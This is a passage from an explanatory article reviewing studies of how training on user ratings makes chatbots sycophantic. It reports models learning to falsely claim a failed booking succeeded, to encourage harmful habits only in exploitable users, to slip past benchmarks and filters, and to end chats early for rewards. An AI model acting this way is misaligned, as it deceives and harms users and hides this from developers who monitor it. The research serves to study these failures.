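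The gap depended on what the user had claimed and who was judging. For valid factual claims on Chatbot Arena it was 14.2 points, which is harmless because the model should agree with these. For invalid claims about morality or personal relationships, it was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, 3.4 among crowdworkers in HH-RLHF, and −2.3 in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people do not favour flattery in general, and that the way developers collect judgements affects the result. Chatbot Arena is probably the closest to ChatGPT's ratings, because its voters are ordinary users of the site.

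### An experiment with simulated users

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what training on users' ratings could do to a model. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with safety training. In most settings, another copy of the same model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs, trained the model on both, and repeated the process with new conversations.

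In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and the user could not see the error. Admitting the failure tended to earn a bad rating, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, it learned to agree with extreme political views. It also learned to leave out the drawbacks when users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking.

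In a fourth setting, which resembled therapy, users described problems such as gambling or drug use, and the model saw notes on each user's background. Williams and colleagues made some users "gameable", meaning that harmful encouragement could win their approval, and hinted at this in the notes by describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the other users appropriate advice.

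Such a small group can matter because the model can treat users differently. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 8 and sensible advice 4, and everyone else does the reverse. If 2% of users are gameable, giving everyone sensible advice gets an average rating of 7.92, while encouraging everyone gets 4.08. A model that cannot tell the groups apart should therefore give sensible advice. A model that can tell them apart gets an average of 8 by encouraging the 2% and giving everyone else sensible advice. The extra 0.08 is enough to reward this behaviour in training, but a developer looking at average ratings could easily overlook it.

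The model could also learn to target gameable users from a cue unrelated to gullibility. In one version, half the users were gameable, and the notes distinguished them only by a preference for red over blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster from these notes than from the original ones. In another version, both groups started with identical messages, so the model had to work out the difference during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

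Standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks missed most of this behaviour, and the model scored about the same on them after training with 2% gameable users as it had before. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to steer users away from booking instead. Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

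The experiment shows how a model responds if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users do so. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the simulation were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never worked and harmful choices that led to good experiences. They did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons.

### Experiments with real users

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained three versions of a Llama model for Meta's AI chatbot, varying only the weight on a signal that predicted whether a user would react to a reply with a heart. That weight was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, while the weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

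| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. From this data, the model learned to say goodbye, sometimes when the user had only just said hello, and to ask about half as many follow-up questions. A developer who read a heart only as "this helped me" or "this pleased me" could not have explained this behaviour, because hearts also reflect when people tend to react.

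Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, so a 28% increase means about 280 more hearts per million replies. The reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals because users rarely reward them. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety signal to counteract this, but safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions trained on hearts.

They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. An increase of ten percentage points in the share of replies given a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. This correlation could arise whether the chatbot helps people or merely pleases them.

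The study found that the model's tone became more cheerful, but it did not measure whether the model endorsed users' false beliefs. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training for warmth raised error rates by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 points when the user stated a belief. Ratings could therefore make a model less accurate by rewarding warmth, even if no user rewarded a false statement.

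Later work has used ratings more cautiously. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for Meta's social chatbots, which the company optimised for engagement. The researchers found users' reactions noisy even after extensive filtering and took their main reward from trained annotators. In the end, they used predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation only to select training examples. They consider it an open question how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning.

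Another approach, used in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), is to predict several user behaviours over different periods, so that developers can reward some and penalise others. For the goodbyes, they could reward hearts and penalise conversations that end too soon. They would still have to decide which behaviours indicate that a reply helped.

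### How much the ratings explain

OpenAI has not published an experiment that repeats the April update without the ratings, so how much they contributed to the sycophancy is unknown. Memory is another possible cause. OpenAI said memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models and found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, without further training. Profiles can also supply the kind of information that Williams and colleagues' model used to single out gameable users.

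Some of the sycophancy may have come from earlier training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using three benchmarks, for nine comparisons in all. After training on example answers but before training on preferences, the models already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

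These results don't rule out a large effect from ChatGPT's ratings, because none of the three models learned from users' ratings and all are small. Many of the example answers also came from larger models that had gone through preference training. But if GPT-4o already tended towards sycophancy, the ratings only had to weaken the signal that was suppressing it, which is close to OpenAI's explanation.

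Reward training of this kind also differs from methods that infer an objective from a list, because the model does not assign probabilities to "help the user" and "please the user". It therefore cannot detect that the ratings fit both and request a reply that would distinguish them. Training strengthens whatever earned high scores, which may be a mixture of the two that varies with the topic or the user. To find out which one prevails, developers have to test the model on questions where the helpful answer is unwelcome.
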